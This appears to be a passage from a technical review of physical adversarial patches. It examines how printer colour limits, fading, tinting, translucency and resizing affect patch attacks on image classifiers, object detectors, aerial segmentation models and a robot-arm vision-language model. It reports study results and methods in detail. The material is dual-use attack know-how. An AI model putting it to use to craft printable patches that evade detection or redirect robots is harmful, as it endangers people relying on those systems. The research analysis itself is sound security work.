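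The nearest-colour version also has a weakness, because it pulls each pixel towards only one colour. Shrestha and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version that pulls each pixel towards its two nearest colours, and they measured distance with ΔE00 instead of red, green and blue values. They also restricted the finished patch to colours from the permitted list, whereas a penalty only makes other colours less likely.

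Every version of the penalty depends on its list of printable colours. If the list comes from someone else's printer, the penalty may push a patch towards colours that the attacker's printer can't make, and away from some that it can. Shrestha and colleagues say that such generic lists are the usual practice and that the original score also used a fixed list. But Tan and colleagues credit Sharif and colleagues with a procedure that measures which colours can be printed. Following it, they printed a palette covering a fifth of the possible colours, photographed it with a phone and reduced the result to 30 printable colours. If their account is right, the original method included a measurement, and the weakness arises when later researchers reuse a list without repeating the measurement.

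It is also hard to tell how much the penalty helps. Tan and colleagues compared the hues in their digital and printed patches and found similarities of 0.82 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. They concluded that the penalty had greatly reduced the loss of colour, but they had used it for all three patches they printed, so they had no print without it for comparison. Comparing hues can also miss a loss of chroma, one of the main changes on the 216-colour chart, because a vivid red and a dull red can have the same hue.

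### Does a printable palette make a weaker patch?

A patch should lose some of its effect when it can use only colours the printer can make. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with the two universal patches that differed only in the colours they could use. All 17 recorded settings, including size, training images and number of steps, were the same. The median distance from the nearest printable colour was 8.0 ΔE00 in the patch that could use colours spread evenly over the full digital range, and 0.0 in the patch limited to the printer's measured gamut.

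Over three seeds each, the two sets of colours gave clearly separate results on six of the eleven models, in simulated aerial images:

| Model | Type | Full digital range | Measured gamut | Ordinary design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.173 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 0.106 | 0.147 | 0.001 |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
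| CLIPSeg, "a car" | Open-vocabulary segmentation | 0.553 | 0.434 | 0.326 |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | Open-vocabulary segmentation | 0.536 | 0.414 | 0.370 |
| FCOS | Detection | 0.066 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.037 |

The figures are average attack success rates, and the last column gives the rate for an ordinary design of the same size. CLIPSeg is an open-vocabulary model, so it segments whatever a text prompt describes. The other segmentation models are closed-set, with a fixed list of categories.

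Printer colours helped on three closed-set models but hurt on CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. The loss looks more serious once the effect of the ordinary design is subtracted, leaving only the part of the success rate due to the pattern. That part fell from 0.227 to 0.108 with the prompt "a car", from 0.166 to 0.044 with "a parked car", and from 0.025 to 0.007 on YOLOv8n, though the YOLOv8n figures are too small for the difference to matter much in practice.

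The largest gain, on DeepLabv3-R101, also calls for caution. This model correctly located only 27% of the vehicles in images without a patch, so its success rates describe a minority of the test images. The gain on SegFormer-B0 covers far more of them, and SegFormer-B0 was also one of the two models used to compute the patches.

Restricting a patch to the measured colours can improve it, for two reasons. The measured colours were not simply a subset of the evenly spaced ones, so the restricted search could produce patches that the other search could not. The search also normally stops at a good pattern without any guarantee that it is the best, so even a search over a wider set of colours can miss a better patch that a narrower search finds.

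Shrestha and colleagues made the comparison entirely in simulation and printed only the patch with measured colours. The comparison therefore shows how planning for a printer's colours helps or hurts an attacker, but not what happens when the attacker fails to plan for them and the printer changes the computed colours, as happened with the toaster sticker.

### The choice of colours matters more than their vividness

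Printable palettes are duller and contain fewer colours, which might explain the gains. With a narrower choice of colours, the computation might optimise fewer details that a distant camera can't see. Shrestha and colleagues tested this idea on SegFormer-B0 with eleven more patches, again changing only the permitted colours.

| What they varied | Values | Success rates, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
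| Mean chroma, with eight colours | 16.4, 32.8, 47.7, 58.6 | 0.103, 0.151, 0.146, 0.142 |
| Number of colours, with chroma near 33 | 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 | 0.110, 0.119, 0.151, 0.107, 0.126 |
| Hues, with eight colours | Three random sets | 0.035, 0.113, 0.136 |

The measured gamut, with a chroma of 32.8 and eight colours, appears in both of the first two rows. Making the palette more vivid changed almost nothing, and only the very dull palette did clearly worse. Performance showed no trend with the number of colours, so the results supported neither part of the explanation.

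For the last row, the researchers kept the lightness and chroma of each of the eight measured colours and gave it a random hue. The three resulting palettes had success rates from 0.035 to 0.136, although they were meant to match in lightness and chroma. Their mean chromas varied from 27.5 to 32.8 because some of the new colours fell outside the range that a file can store. This variation doesn't explain the spread in success rates, since the palette with the lowest mean chroma had the highest success rate.

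Most of the range comes from one patch, however. Each palette had only one run, and the standard deviation between seeds on this model was about 0.018, so ordinary variation could explain the gap between 0.113 and 0.136 and the gap between 0.136 and the measured gamut's 0.151. The result of 0.035 is much too low to be explained that way. This is good evidence that a poor choice of hues can make a patch far less effective on this model, but three palettes are too few to show how often that happens, and no one has yet explained why some hues work better than others.

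The summary figures are therefore less useful for judging a printer than they seem. A printer that loses 46% of chroma may still produce a strong patch if the attacker computes the patch for that printer's colours. Another printer with a smaller average colour error could produce a weaker one if it loses the particular hues that make the model misclassify.

### Allowing for the printer during the computation

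Restricting the palette keeps the patch within the printer's gamut, but the printed colours may still differ somewhat from those in the file. Other methods account for this error when computing the patch, and differ mainly in how much printing they require beforehand.

| Method | How it represents printing | Prints needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Random colour error | Random shifts around the file's colours | None |
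| Worst-case brightness error | The shift that hurts the patch most | None |
| Learned colour calibration | A small network that predicts printed colours | Calibration samples |
| Learned print simulator | A larger network that imitates whole prints | About 100 images |
| Real printing in the loop | Actual prints and photographs | One at every step |

Adding random colour errors during optimisation takes the least work, and Athalye and colleagues did this for their 3D-printed objects. But the random shifts cancel out on average, whereas a printer shifts colours in a consistent direction, usually towards grey. Suppose a pure red of (1, 0, 0) prints as (0.75, 0.2, 0.2). Athalye and colleagues' range doesn't include that result, because a shift of at most 0.15 can't raise the green and blue values from 0 to 0.2. A wider range would include it, but the patch would then also be optimised for many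 errors that the printer never makes.

*Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (Wang and Wang, 2023) describes an attack on image classifiers that is designed for the worst colour error from printing instead of the average one. The attack replaces each colour value δ with λ·δ^γ, where λ scales the brightness and γ mainly changes the middle tones. With λ = 0.9 and γ = 1.2, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.79 and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.39. Each step adjusts the patch to strengthen the attack, then adjusts λ and γ to weaken it. The method also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), because lower contrast in print can erase small details.

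Varying λ and γ covers prints that are too dark or too light better than prints that are too dull. A colour value of 0 stays 0 whatever λ and γ are, so a pure red can become darker but can't gain any green or blue.

Wang and Wang then printed patches on a photo printer and tested them on ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, with a water bottle, a roll of toilet paper and a computer mouse. The classifier mislabelled all three objects when a patch was beside them. It labelled them correctly when a print of the picture the patch was made from replaced it, so simple covering didn't cause the errors. Three objects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the test didn't include a patch computed the ordinary way, so we can't tell whether the brightness adjustment made any difference.

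A learned colour calibration can account for a consistent shift in a patch's colours. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They used a small neural network to predict how printing and capture would change the patch's colours, and computed the patch with the predicted colours. In one set of 15 trials, the robot was told to pick up a carrot, and a printed patch on the table was meant to make it pick up a knife instead. The patch redirected at least one step of the model's reasoning in 13 trials, and the robot completed the attacker's task in five.

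Huang and colleagues combined the calibration with EOT and a correction for the camera's viewpoint, so these rates are for the whole method, not the calibration alone. An attacker also has to calibrate for a particular set-up, because a network trained on one combination of printer, paper, camera and lighting may predict the wrong colours for another.

### When the print adds something new

A printer can also add marks, such as the dot pattern of the ink. These usually have little to do with the object in a photograph, but a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document relies on them. *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on such a classifier. The researchers altered a scanned document so that the classifier no longer recognised the printer, then printed it again on the same machine.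 The second printing restored the marks that the attack was meant to hide.

Random changes in brightness, contrast, position, size and rotation were not enough to solve this. The researchers therefore trained two image-generating networks on 100 images from the printer, each to imitate how a digital image looks after printing and scanning. They included both networks among the random changes in EOT. Unlike a colour calibration, these networks can also imitate texture and the spread of ink.

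The test used 20 documents, all of which the classifier had identified correctly. It chose ten small tiles from each document and took a majority vote. The following results are for an attack that builds the perturbation in many small steps:

| Computation | Largest change allowed | Documents misclassified after reprinting |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated changes | 0.03 | 10% |
| Random changes | 0.15 | 25% |
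| Random changes and print simulators | 0.40 | 70% |

The increase from 25% to 70% is nine more documents out of 20. A second attack method gave a similar pattern, with rates of 10%, 20% and 65%. These increases can't all be attributed to the simulators, because Purnekar and colleagues also raised the limit on the perturbation each time, as the middle column shows. Their measurements of image quality imply that the typical change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.10 with random changes alone and 0.22 with the simulators. Separating the two causes would require a test with perturbations of equal strength.

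The task also makes printing look more harmful than it would be for most patches, because the dot patterns a printer adds help the classifier here but wouldn't help it recognise a banana. The perturbations covered the whole document, so the percentages don't apply to a sticker.

### Using the real printer at every step

The clearest printed test of a remedy on an ordinary image classifier, in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024), keeps the perturbation limit equal. It avoids simulation by printing and photographing the altered images during the computation. This is difficult because computing an attack requires knowing how a small change in the file would change the classifier's answer, and nobody can calculate that exactly through a real printer and camera.

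Their solution is called a straight-through estimator. Let x + δ be the altered image in the file, and d(x + δ) the same image after printing, photographing and cropping. The classifier f receives

f(x + δ + C), where C = d(x + δ) − (x + δ).

The researchers obtain C from the photograph and treat it as a constant when calculating how to change δ. If a pixel is 0.90 in the file and 0.70 in the photograph, C is −0.20. The classifier receives the true value of 0.70, but in the calculation, raising the file's value by 0.01 also raises the photograph's value by 0.01, when the real increase might be only 0.006. This error does little harm because the attack uses only the direction of each change, not its size.

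Xu and colleagues tested this with six ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-50 classifier, an office laser printer and a phone. The classifier labelled five of the six unaltered photographs correctly, both as digital files and as prints. The researchers then compared an ordinary 12-step digital attack with the same attack using real prints.

| Largest change, in levels out of 255 | Correct in print, digital attack | Correct in print, attack using real prints |
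|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The order was reversed when the images were tested as digital files. The classifier gave no correct answers against the digital attack at any strength, but between three and five against the images computed with real prints. A researcher who tested only the files would therefore have chosen the method that was less effective in print.

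The sample is very small, but the advantage appears at every strength. Since the images, limits and number of steps were the same, the difference probably comes from including the printer. How well the images would work elsewhere is less clear. The researchers used the same printer and phone as in the computation and photographed each printout once, so they didn't test a second print or a different camera. The method is also laborious. Each 12-step run took 13 printouts, and the whole experiment took 113, whereas the patches in Shrestha and colleagues' controlled comparison needed 3,000 steps each.

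The method's assumption that the printed colour changes with the colour in the file would also be less reliable for a bold patch. If a colour is already outside the printer's gamut, making it more vivid in the file may not change the print. This problem should arise less often with faint changes to an ordinary photograph than with a patch full of saturated colours.

Xu and colleagues extended the method to patches, but only in a driving simulator, with the object detector Faster R-CNN and 20 scenes. The simulator's renderer took the place of the printer and camera. The detector's average precision was 44.81% with no patch, 38.73% with an unrestricted patch computed without the renderer, and 0% when the computation included the renderer. That is a large effect for a patch, but the distortions came from simulated light and materials, not ink.

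## What do fading, tinting and blending into the surface do?

A patch's colours can keep changing after printing. Light fades the ink, a coloured film over the print tints it, and a thin or translucent print lets the surface behind it show through. These changes differ mainly in how they affect contrast, the difference in brightness or colour between neighbouring parts of the pattern.

### What each change does to contrast

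Take two neighbouring pixels in a patch, with brightness values of 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | 0.9 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Uniform shift of 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Uniform shift of 0.2, with clipping | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 30% fade towards white paper | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Opacity of 0.7 over a 0.5 grey | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

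A uniform shift adds the same amount to every pixel, so the difference between two pixels stays the same unless a value reaches the end of the scale. Fading mixes each colour p with the paper colour w to give (1 − k)p + kw, where k is the fraction of the ink's colour that has gone. Translucency mixes in the surface colour s instead, giving αp + (1 − α)s, where α is the patch's opacity. Subtracting one pixel from another cancels the paper or surface term and leaves the original difference multiplied by 1 − k or α. A 30% fade and an opacity of 0.7 therefore reduce contrast by the same amount, although the faded patch is paler.

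The surface cancels out of the difference between the two patch pixels only if it is plain. If it has a pattern with values of 0.3 and 0.7, the difference at an opacity of 0.7 is 0.68 when the lighter pixel lies over the lighter part of the surface, and 0.44 when it lies over the darker part.

A tint multiplies each colour channel by its own factor. A blue film that passes 10% of red light and 90% of blue light would reduce a difference of 0.80 to 0.08 in the red channel, but only to 0.72 in the blue channel.

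Contrast matters because many filters in a classifier's first layer compare neighbouring pixels. The simplest of these subtracts one pixel from the next. Its output for this pair is 0.80, which a small uniform shift leaves unchanged and the fade reduces to 0.56. Other filters respond to colour itself, so a shift may still weaken the patch somewhat. The effect of a fade also depends on how much stronger the patch is than the minimum required to fool the model.

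### Shifting the colours and blurring the pattern

In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) compared a uniform shift with a slight blur in digital tests. The patches measured 70 × 70 pixels and covered about a tenth of each image. Shao computed them on one ResNet50 classifier and tested them on another, trained separately, using 1,000 ImageNet images. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the chosen target label.

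Shao also computed paler patches by adding a penalty that pulled their colours towards white. The first column below gives each patch's brightness range, where 1 means no restriction. "Drift" is a random error in each colour value, up to the stated percentage of that value, meant to imitate printing.

| Brightness range | Unchanged | Uniform shift | Blur | 10% drift | 20% drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
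| 1 | 89.4% | 90.8% | 47.8% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 87.9% | 22.7% | 84.2% | 67.2% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 75.3% | 10.1% | 68.6% | 27.3% |

The shift changed the success rate by less than two percentage points, which could be chance with 1,000 images. The blur, which mixed each pixel with its immediate neighbours, cut the rate by almost half for the unrestricted patch and by more for the paler ones. Shao concluded that local texture is a patch's key feature and that it doesn't need particular colours.

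The evidence about colour is weaker than it looks because Shao added the same value to red, green and blue, which changes a patch's brightness more than its hue. The shift also had to be small enough to avoid clipping, so a patch that already used nearly the whole brightness range could be shifted only slightly. The result therefore covers only mild shifts that preserve contrast, and Shao does not report their size.

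A 20% error in a value of 0.9 is 0.18, which is three quarters of the palest patch's range but less than a fifth of the unrestricted patch's. This probably explains why drift removed almost two thirds of the palest patch's success but very little of the unrestricted one's. A sun-faded patch is also pale, so dirt, camera noise and other errors may harm it more than they would harm a fresh print.

Shao's method looked for the best pattern within a narrow range of 0.35, whereas a patch that fades on a wall keeps a pattern computed for full contrast. The method's 89.5% success rate at that range therefore does not show that a patch stays equally effective as it fades. Shao also printed patches and photographed them in daylight and warm indoor light, but reports only the model's answers for example photographs, not a success rate for the printed patches.

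### Tinted light on a printed patch

Real coloured light can weaken an adversarial patch much more than a digital colour change does. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, printed a patch on ordinary paper and placed it in an indoor scene with a few household objects, where it was meant to stop the object detector YOLOv3 from finding the objects around it. Under a coloured lamp, the patch failed when the lamp's hue was between about 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta. Changing the image's hue digitally weakened the patch only a little, and at different hues.

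They also trained a small network to find the digital colour settings that best imitated the lamp. In one matched pair of real and digital tests, the detector's mAP with the patch present was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation. A lower mAP means a stronger attack, so the digital test greatly overstated how well the patch would work under the real lamp.

A blue lamp gives the red and green channels little light, which removes most of the contrast in them. Changing the hue digitally mostly moves colour differences from one channel to another. This difference may explain part of the gap. To imitate the lamp, the researchers had to change brightness, contrast and saturation as well as hue, which fits this explanation. They suggest another possible cause, that the detector's training photographs contained few red and violet scenes.

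With the camera's exposure fixed, the patch also stopped working once the scene was bright enough to clip the image, while dimmer light made little difference. Because all these changes affected the whole scene, the experiment provides indirect evidence about tinted film or bleached ink, which changes only the patch.

### Is it the pattern or the colours?

In *CAPGen*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate a patch's pattern from its colours. They represented a patch as three base colours and a map showing which colour each pixel takes. They could then change either one alone, by replacing the colours or scrambling the map. They tested the patches digitally on photographs of pedestrians against six object detectors, computing patches separately for each detector. The table gives the average mAP on a scale from 0 to 100.

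| Patch | Average mAP |
|---|---|
| Original patch | 19.58 |
| Same pattern, first set of new colours | 22.92 |
| Same pattern, second set of new colours | 26.08 |
| New colours, pattern computed for them | 48.04 and 48.15 |
| New colours, random pattern | 82.38 and 82.18 |
| Plain grey patch | 81.84 |

Compared with the grey patch, a control of the same size, the original patch lowered mAP by 62.3 points, and the recoloured patches kept 95% and 90% of that reduction. A random arrangement of the new colours lowered mAP no more than plain grey did. In a second test, on images of vehicles, recolouring again weakened the patch only slightly.

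Li and colleagues concluded that pattern matters more than colour, partly because the recoloured patches did much better than patterns computed for the new colours. That comparison is doubtful because the computation missed a much stronger pattern available in the same colours. The recoloured patch scored 22.92, while the patch computed for the same three colours scored 48.04.

Recolouring a patch could also destroy its effect on a model other than the one it was computed on. A patch computed on the detector YOLOv5s lowered the mAP of another detector, YOLOv4, to 58.75. With the recoloured patch, YOLOv4 scored 86.36, slightly higher than its 83.47 with the grey patch.

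*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports the opposite result for whole palettes. Its patterns look like splinter camouflage and consist of 256 cells, each with one colour from a fixed palette. The computation moves the cells but can't change their colours. In digital tests with the patterns covering the clothes of simulated people, the detector YOLOv10b had an average precision of 0.59 to 0.70 with random patterns and 0.26 to 0.29 with computed ones. When the researchers replaced a computed pattern's palette with another camouflage palette, the pattern performed like a random one.

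The choice of replacement colours could explain why the two studies' results differ. Li and colleagues' two sets are similar. Each has a green, which is the lightest colour, and two darker colours between red and blue. Palettes for forest, desert and night differ far more, and swapping them may turn a light cell dark. If neighbouring areas with brightness 0.9 and 0.1 change to 0.2 and 0.7, their difference goes from 0.8 to −0.5, reversing the edge between them.

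Changes to single colours fit this explanation. In one camouflage pattern, lightening the darkest green until it was almost lime raised average precision by about 0.17, which weakened the attack, while making it more saturated had almost no effect. But hue also mattered, as turning another green to cyan strengthened the attack and shifting it further towards purple weakened it.

Both studies are consistent with the palette tests by Shrestha and colleagues, in which the choice of hues strongly affected success. They computed a new patch for each palette, so their results show which colours allow a strong pattern. Li and colleagues changed the colours of finished patterns. The choice of colours can therefore affect how strong a patch can be made, even if the finished patch still works after a colour change that keeps its light and dark areas in place.

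### Patches designed to be see-through

Translucency reduces contrast, but it also makes a large patch less conspicuous. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, used this to trade opacity for size. They computed a mask M along with the patch, giving each pixel its own opacity between 0 and 1. The mask takes the place of α in the blending equation, so the computation now chooses the opacity. They measured how conspicuous a patch was by its obtrusiveness,

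PO(M) = (sum of all opacities in the mask) / (height × width of the mask),

and minimised the loss

L = L_target + γ·PO(M)².

The first term is small when the classifier gives the target label, and γ sets how heavily the method penalises opacity. Fendley and colleagues started with a high γ and lowered it each time the loss had stayed low for several iterations, so the patch began faint and could gradually become more solid.

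The researchers tested the patches digitally on ResNet50 with 512 ImageNet images. The translucent patches were 40% to 50% as wide as the image. For each one, they also computed a smaller opaque patch with the same obtrusiveness. The formula as written gives every opaque patch an obtrusiveness of 1, whatever its size, so this comparison only makes sense if the total opacity is divided by the area of the whole image.

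On that reading, a patch 45% as wide as the image with an average opacity of 0.5 has a score of 0.45² × 0.5, or about 0.10. An opaque patch with the same score is only 32% as wide as the image, or 25% if the translucent patch's average opacity is 0.3. Fendley and colleagues found that success fell sharply for patches below about 30% of the image's width, so the opaque patches were at a disadvantage when the translucent ones were very faint.

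In a plot from *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021), translucent patches generally did as well as opaque ones or better at scores between about 0.04 and 0.16. This is good evidence that a large, faint patch can match a small, solid one on a classifier. It does not show that people would overlook the faint patch, because the researchers did not test the score against human perception.

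It also doesn't show what happens when an opaque patch becomes translucent by accident. The computed mask can keep the important parts solid and make the rest faint, while thin ink or clear film weakens important and unimportant parts alike. Such a mask is also difficult to print. Printers normally put no ink where a file is white, so on clear film the white parts of a patch become transparent unless the printer can print white ink.

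### How quickly does a print fade?

No published study appears to have aged a printed adversarial patch and measured its success before and after. Woo and Lee applied their simulated weather to the whole image after pasting in the patch, so the patch never faded while the scene around it stayed the same.

The closest thing to an ageing test is in *ITPATCH*, a study of traffic-sign recognition by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024). Their patch uses fluorescent ink that is transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow. They observed the unlit ink for up to five days and found that, rather than fading, it became slightly visible, with an opacity of up to 0.1. They did not report whether the glowing patch became less effective over that time.

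Print researchers have measured how prints fade with exposure to light, which they express in lux-hours, the brightness of the light multiplied by time. Aardenburg Imaging and Archives (2015) tested an Epson photo printer with its standard inks on a pearl-finish art paper. The most fragile tenth of the colours reached the test's limit for colour change after 59 million lux-hours, and the average colour after 83 million. With the same printer and inks on a smoother paper, the figures were 51 and 84 million.

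An exposure of 59 million lux-hours equals 590 hours of full midday sun (about 100,000 lux), or about 74 days at eight hours a day. On an office wall lit at 500 lux for 12 hours a day, it would take about 27 years. A patch outdoors would probably fade sooner than this estimate, because the rating is for prints on display, which don't have to withstand rain. The weakest colours reached the limit sooner than the average, by a factor of 1.4 on one paper and 1.6 on the other. Aardenburg treats a factor below 2 as fairly even fading, so a patch on these papers should lose contrast, but its hues should change less than if one ink faded much faster than the others.

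These figures can't simply be scaled to other prints. According to ASTM, a standards body, colour change isn't proportional to exposure time, and it depends on the material, the thickness of the ink and whether the printed area is solid or made of dots. For other kinds of print, ISO's *Imaging materials* (2018) compared an accelerated weathering test with exposure at nine outdoor sites, using five digital printing technologies.

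The test method behind that comparison, published by ISO (2011), covers vinyl and laminated prints, the usual materials for outdoor stickers. It leaves users to decide when a print has failed. For an adversarial patch, that point could be the exposure at which its success rate has fallen by half. To find it, a tester would need to expose several copies of the same patch for different lengths of time and photograph them under the same light as a copy kept in the dark.

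## What happens when a patch is resized or loses fine detail?

A patch printed in perfect colours can still be the wrong size, for instance when a printer scales the page to fit the paper. Resizing a patch affects both how much of the image it fills and how much of its detail survives, but these can also change separately. Shrinking a whole photograph removes detail without changing the patch's share of the image, while enlarging a finished patch increases its share without adding detail.

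### The share of the image that a patch fills

Brown and colleagues measured how well their patches worked at a range of sizes, using 400 images for each size. They computed one patch on five classifiers and averaged its results over all five. They tested a white-box patch on the single classifier used to compute it, and a black-box patch computed on four of the classifiers on the fifth. They used a picture of a toaster as the control.

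Success rose with size, but the toaster picture's weak results show that covering a large share of the image is not enough without the right pattern. With 400 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference. Brown and colleagues add that it takes a much larger patch to make an unfamiliar classifier give one chosen label, in any image and at any position, than to cause some error in one known image. They cite an attack of the easier kind that fooled a model on most images by changing one pixel out of 1,024.

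Later tests on classifiers gave similar results. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) repeated the comparison with ten randomly chosen target labels. Its stickers did about as well as Brown and colleagues' and better than a large picture of the target. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), success on a ResNet classifier rose steadily as patches grew from 8 × 8 to 128 × 128 pixels, and was close to 100% from 64 × 64 upwards. If the images had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, a 64 × 64 patch fills about 8% of the image. That is almost the same size at which Fendley and colleagues' steep fall begins, since 30% of the image's width is 9% of its area.

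Those patches were all available at the size of the test. Shao instead enlarged a finished one, the palest of the brightness-restricted patches, and tested it digitally on ResNet50:

| Patch size in pixels | Share of the image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 × 70, as computed | 9.8% | 74.2% |
| 84 × 84 | 14.1% | 83.4% |
| 98 × 98 | 19.1% | 87.4% |
| 112 × 112 | 25.0% | 88.4% |

Enlarging the patch made it more effective, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the last gain of one point could be due to chance with 1,000 images. Shao also found that an enlarged patch did worse than one computed at the larger size. A patch printed too large should therefore work better than it would at its intended size, but not as well as one computed at the printed size.

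Larger patches also succeed more often against object detectors. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) compared each patch with a white control patch of the same size in the same place. Patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels never exceeded a 50% success rate. At 100 × 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the image, the rate passed 90%, and larger patches added little. The test used only eight images, so these thresholds are rough. They were also measured on detectors, which can respond to a small region of an image, whereas a classifier produces one answer from the whole image.

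### How detail disappears

When a patch shrinks, several of its pixels are combined into one image pixel, whose value is roughly their average. Suppose a patch has stripes one pixel wide that alternate between light (0.9) and dark (0.1). At half the width, each pair becomes a single pixel of 0.5, and the stripes turn into an even grey. Stripes three pixels wide become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so they remain visible but have softer edges.

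Enlarging a patch digitally adds pixels, which the software fills in by interpolation. Between neighbouring pixels with values of 0.9 and 0.1, it might insert two with values of 0.63 and 0.37. The light and dark areas remain, but the largest step between neighbours drops from 0.8 to about 0.27. Every feature of the pattern also becomes wider, so the pattern may no longer match the filters it was computed to activate. Either effect could explain the shortfall of Shao's enlarged patches.

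Shrestha and colleagues give a formula for the number of patch pixels that fall across one image pixel:

ρ = R · g / s

Here R is the number of pixels along one side of the patch, s is the length of that side in metres, and g is the width of the ground that one image pixel covers. A patch with 256 pixels across 2.0 metres, seen at 0.056 metres per image pixel, has

ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17.

At ρ = 7.17, the whole patch is only 36 image pixels wide, and each image pixel blends about 51 patch pixels. Detail as fine as a single patch pixel is already lost at a ρ of about 2, because a light pixel and its dark neighbour fall into the same image pixel. For a repeating pattern to remain visible at 7.17, one light band and one dark band must together span at least 14 patch pixels, or 11 centimetres on the vehicle's roof.

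Printing the patch at half the intended width removes three quarters of its area and, by the same formula, doubles ρ to 14.3. Raising the file's resolution doesn't help, because a larger R only means that more pixels are averaged together. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blurred the patch at every step of the computation, by an amount set by ρ, so that the pattern couldn't depend on detail the camera would lose.

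Software usually shrinks the whole photograph to a small fixed size before classification, so this resizing, rather than the camera, often limits the detail in a patch. Shao's classifiers took images 224 pixels wide. A 256-pixel patch that fills 30% of that width is reduced to 67 pixels, for a ρ of 3.8. At 10% of the width, it is reduced to 22 pixels and ρ is 11.4, however sharp the original photograph. A patch that fills less of the image therefore always loses detail too, and the size curves for classifiers measure the combined effect of smaller size and lost detail.

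### Losing detail without losing area

A test in *Area is all you need* comes closer to separating the effect of size from the effect of lost detail. A shirt covered in a repeating pattern, each element 8 centimetres wide, hid its wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in 89% of video frames. Shrinking the frames from 1920 × 1080 pixels to half that width and height lowered the rate to 79%, and shrinking them to a quarter lowered it to 7%. The pattern filled the same share of the frame throughout. The smallest frames usually kept enough detail for the detector to find the person, but too little for the pattern to work.

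YOLOv2 rescales every frame to a fixed size, usually a few hundred pixels across, which may explain the sudden drop. The first reduction may have removed mostly detail that the detector would have discarded anyway. Against a classifier that shrinks its input, a patch should also lose little of its effect at first and then lose it steeply.

Distance has a similar effect because it makes both the object and the patch smaller in the image. Shrestha and colleagues tested their printable two-metre patch on the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 in simulated views from almost directly above. The middle column of the table below is calculated from the camera's focal length.

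| Altitude | Patch pixels per image pixel | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 3.4–5.4 | 0.691 |
| 30–40 m | 5.4–7.2 | 0.182 |
| 40–50 m | 7.2–9.0 | 0.067 |
| 50–63 m | 9.0–11.3 | 0.036 |

An ordinary design of the same size had near-zero success at every altitude, so the decline is specific to the computed pattern. Shrestha and colleagues consider the decline consistent with the loss of detail, but that can't easily explain the largest drop, from 0.691 to 0.182 between the two lowest altitude bands. They had blurred the pattern for a ρ of 7.17, which corresponds to about 40 metres, and below that height the camera should capture most of the detail that remained after blurring. The patch and the vehicle also cover fewer image pixels from higher up, which may itself reduce success. Each band contains only 55 to 68 usable images, of just three vehicles.

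Adversarial patches contain a lot of fine detail. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) compared patches with ordinary regions of photographs using a wavelet transform, which splits an image into layers of detail from fine to coarse. It tested five examples each of two kinds of pattern computed against the detector Faster R-CNN. Both kinds were much stronger than the ordinary regions in the five finest layers, but in the sixth, one was only about as strong as they were. The excess covers a wide range of scales, so a patch that loses its finest layer still has unusual structure left, though the comparison doesn't show which layers fool the detector. On a classifier, Shao's slight blur cut the unrestricted patch's success by almost half, which suggests that the finest layers matter there.

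### The size computed for and the size printed

A patch might fail at a new size simply because it was computed for a different one. *Area is all you need* tested this with printed T-shirts. One pattern was computed for a patch 30% of the size of the box around a person, and the other for a patch 20% of that size. Each pattern was printed on shirts at two sizes. One person wore the shirts 2 metres from a phone camera and turned about 20 degrees to either side, which gave about 200 frames per shirt. The results are the percentage of frames in which YOLOv2 found no person.

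| Pattern | Printed at 35 × 25 cm | Printed at 25 × 19 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Computed for the large size | 43% | 22% |
| Computed for the small size | 0% | 2% |

A shirt with a black-and-white checkerboard scored 0%. Neither a match between the two sizes nor printed area can explain the results alone, because the small pattern hardly worked when printed small and did no better when printed large. The detector's average confidence that it saw a person was 0.83 with the checkerboard, 0.70 with the small pattern printed large and 0.64 with it printed small, so matching the sizes helped this pattern only slightly.

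The size used in the computation made the greatest difference. *Area is all you need* suggests that a very small patch may provide too little gradient for the computation. The result for the large pattern is more useful for judging a printing error. With 46% less area, that pattern lost about half its success. However, each pattern came from a single computation, and frames from one six-second video are far from independent, so another pair of patches could give quite different figures.

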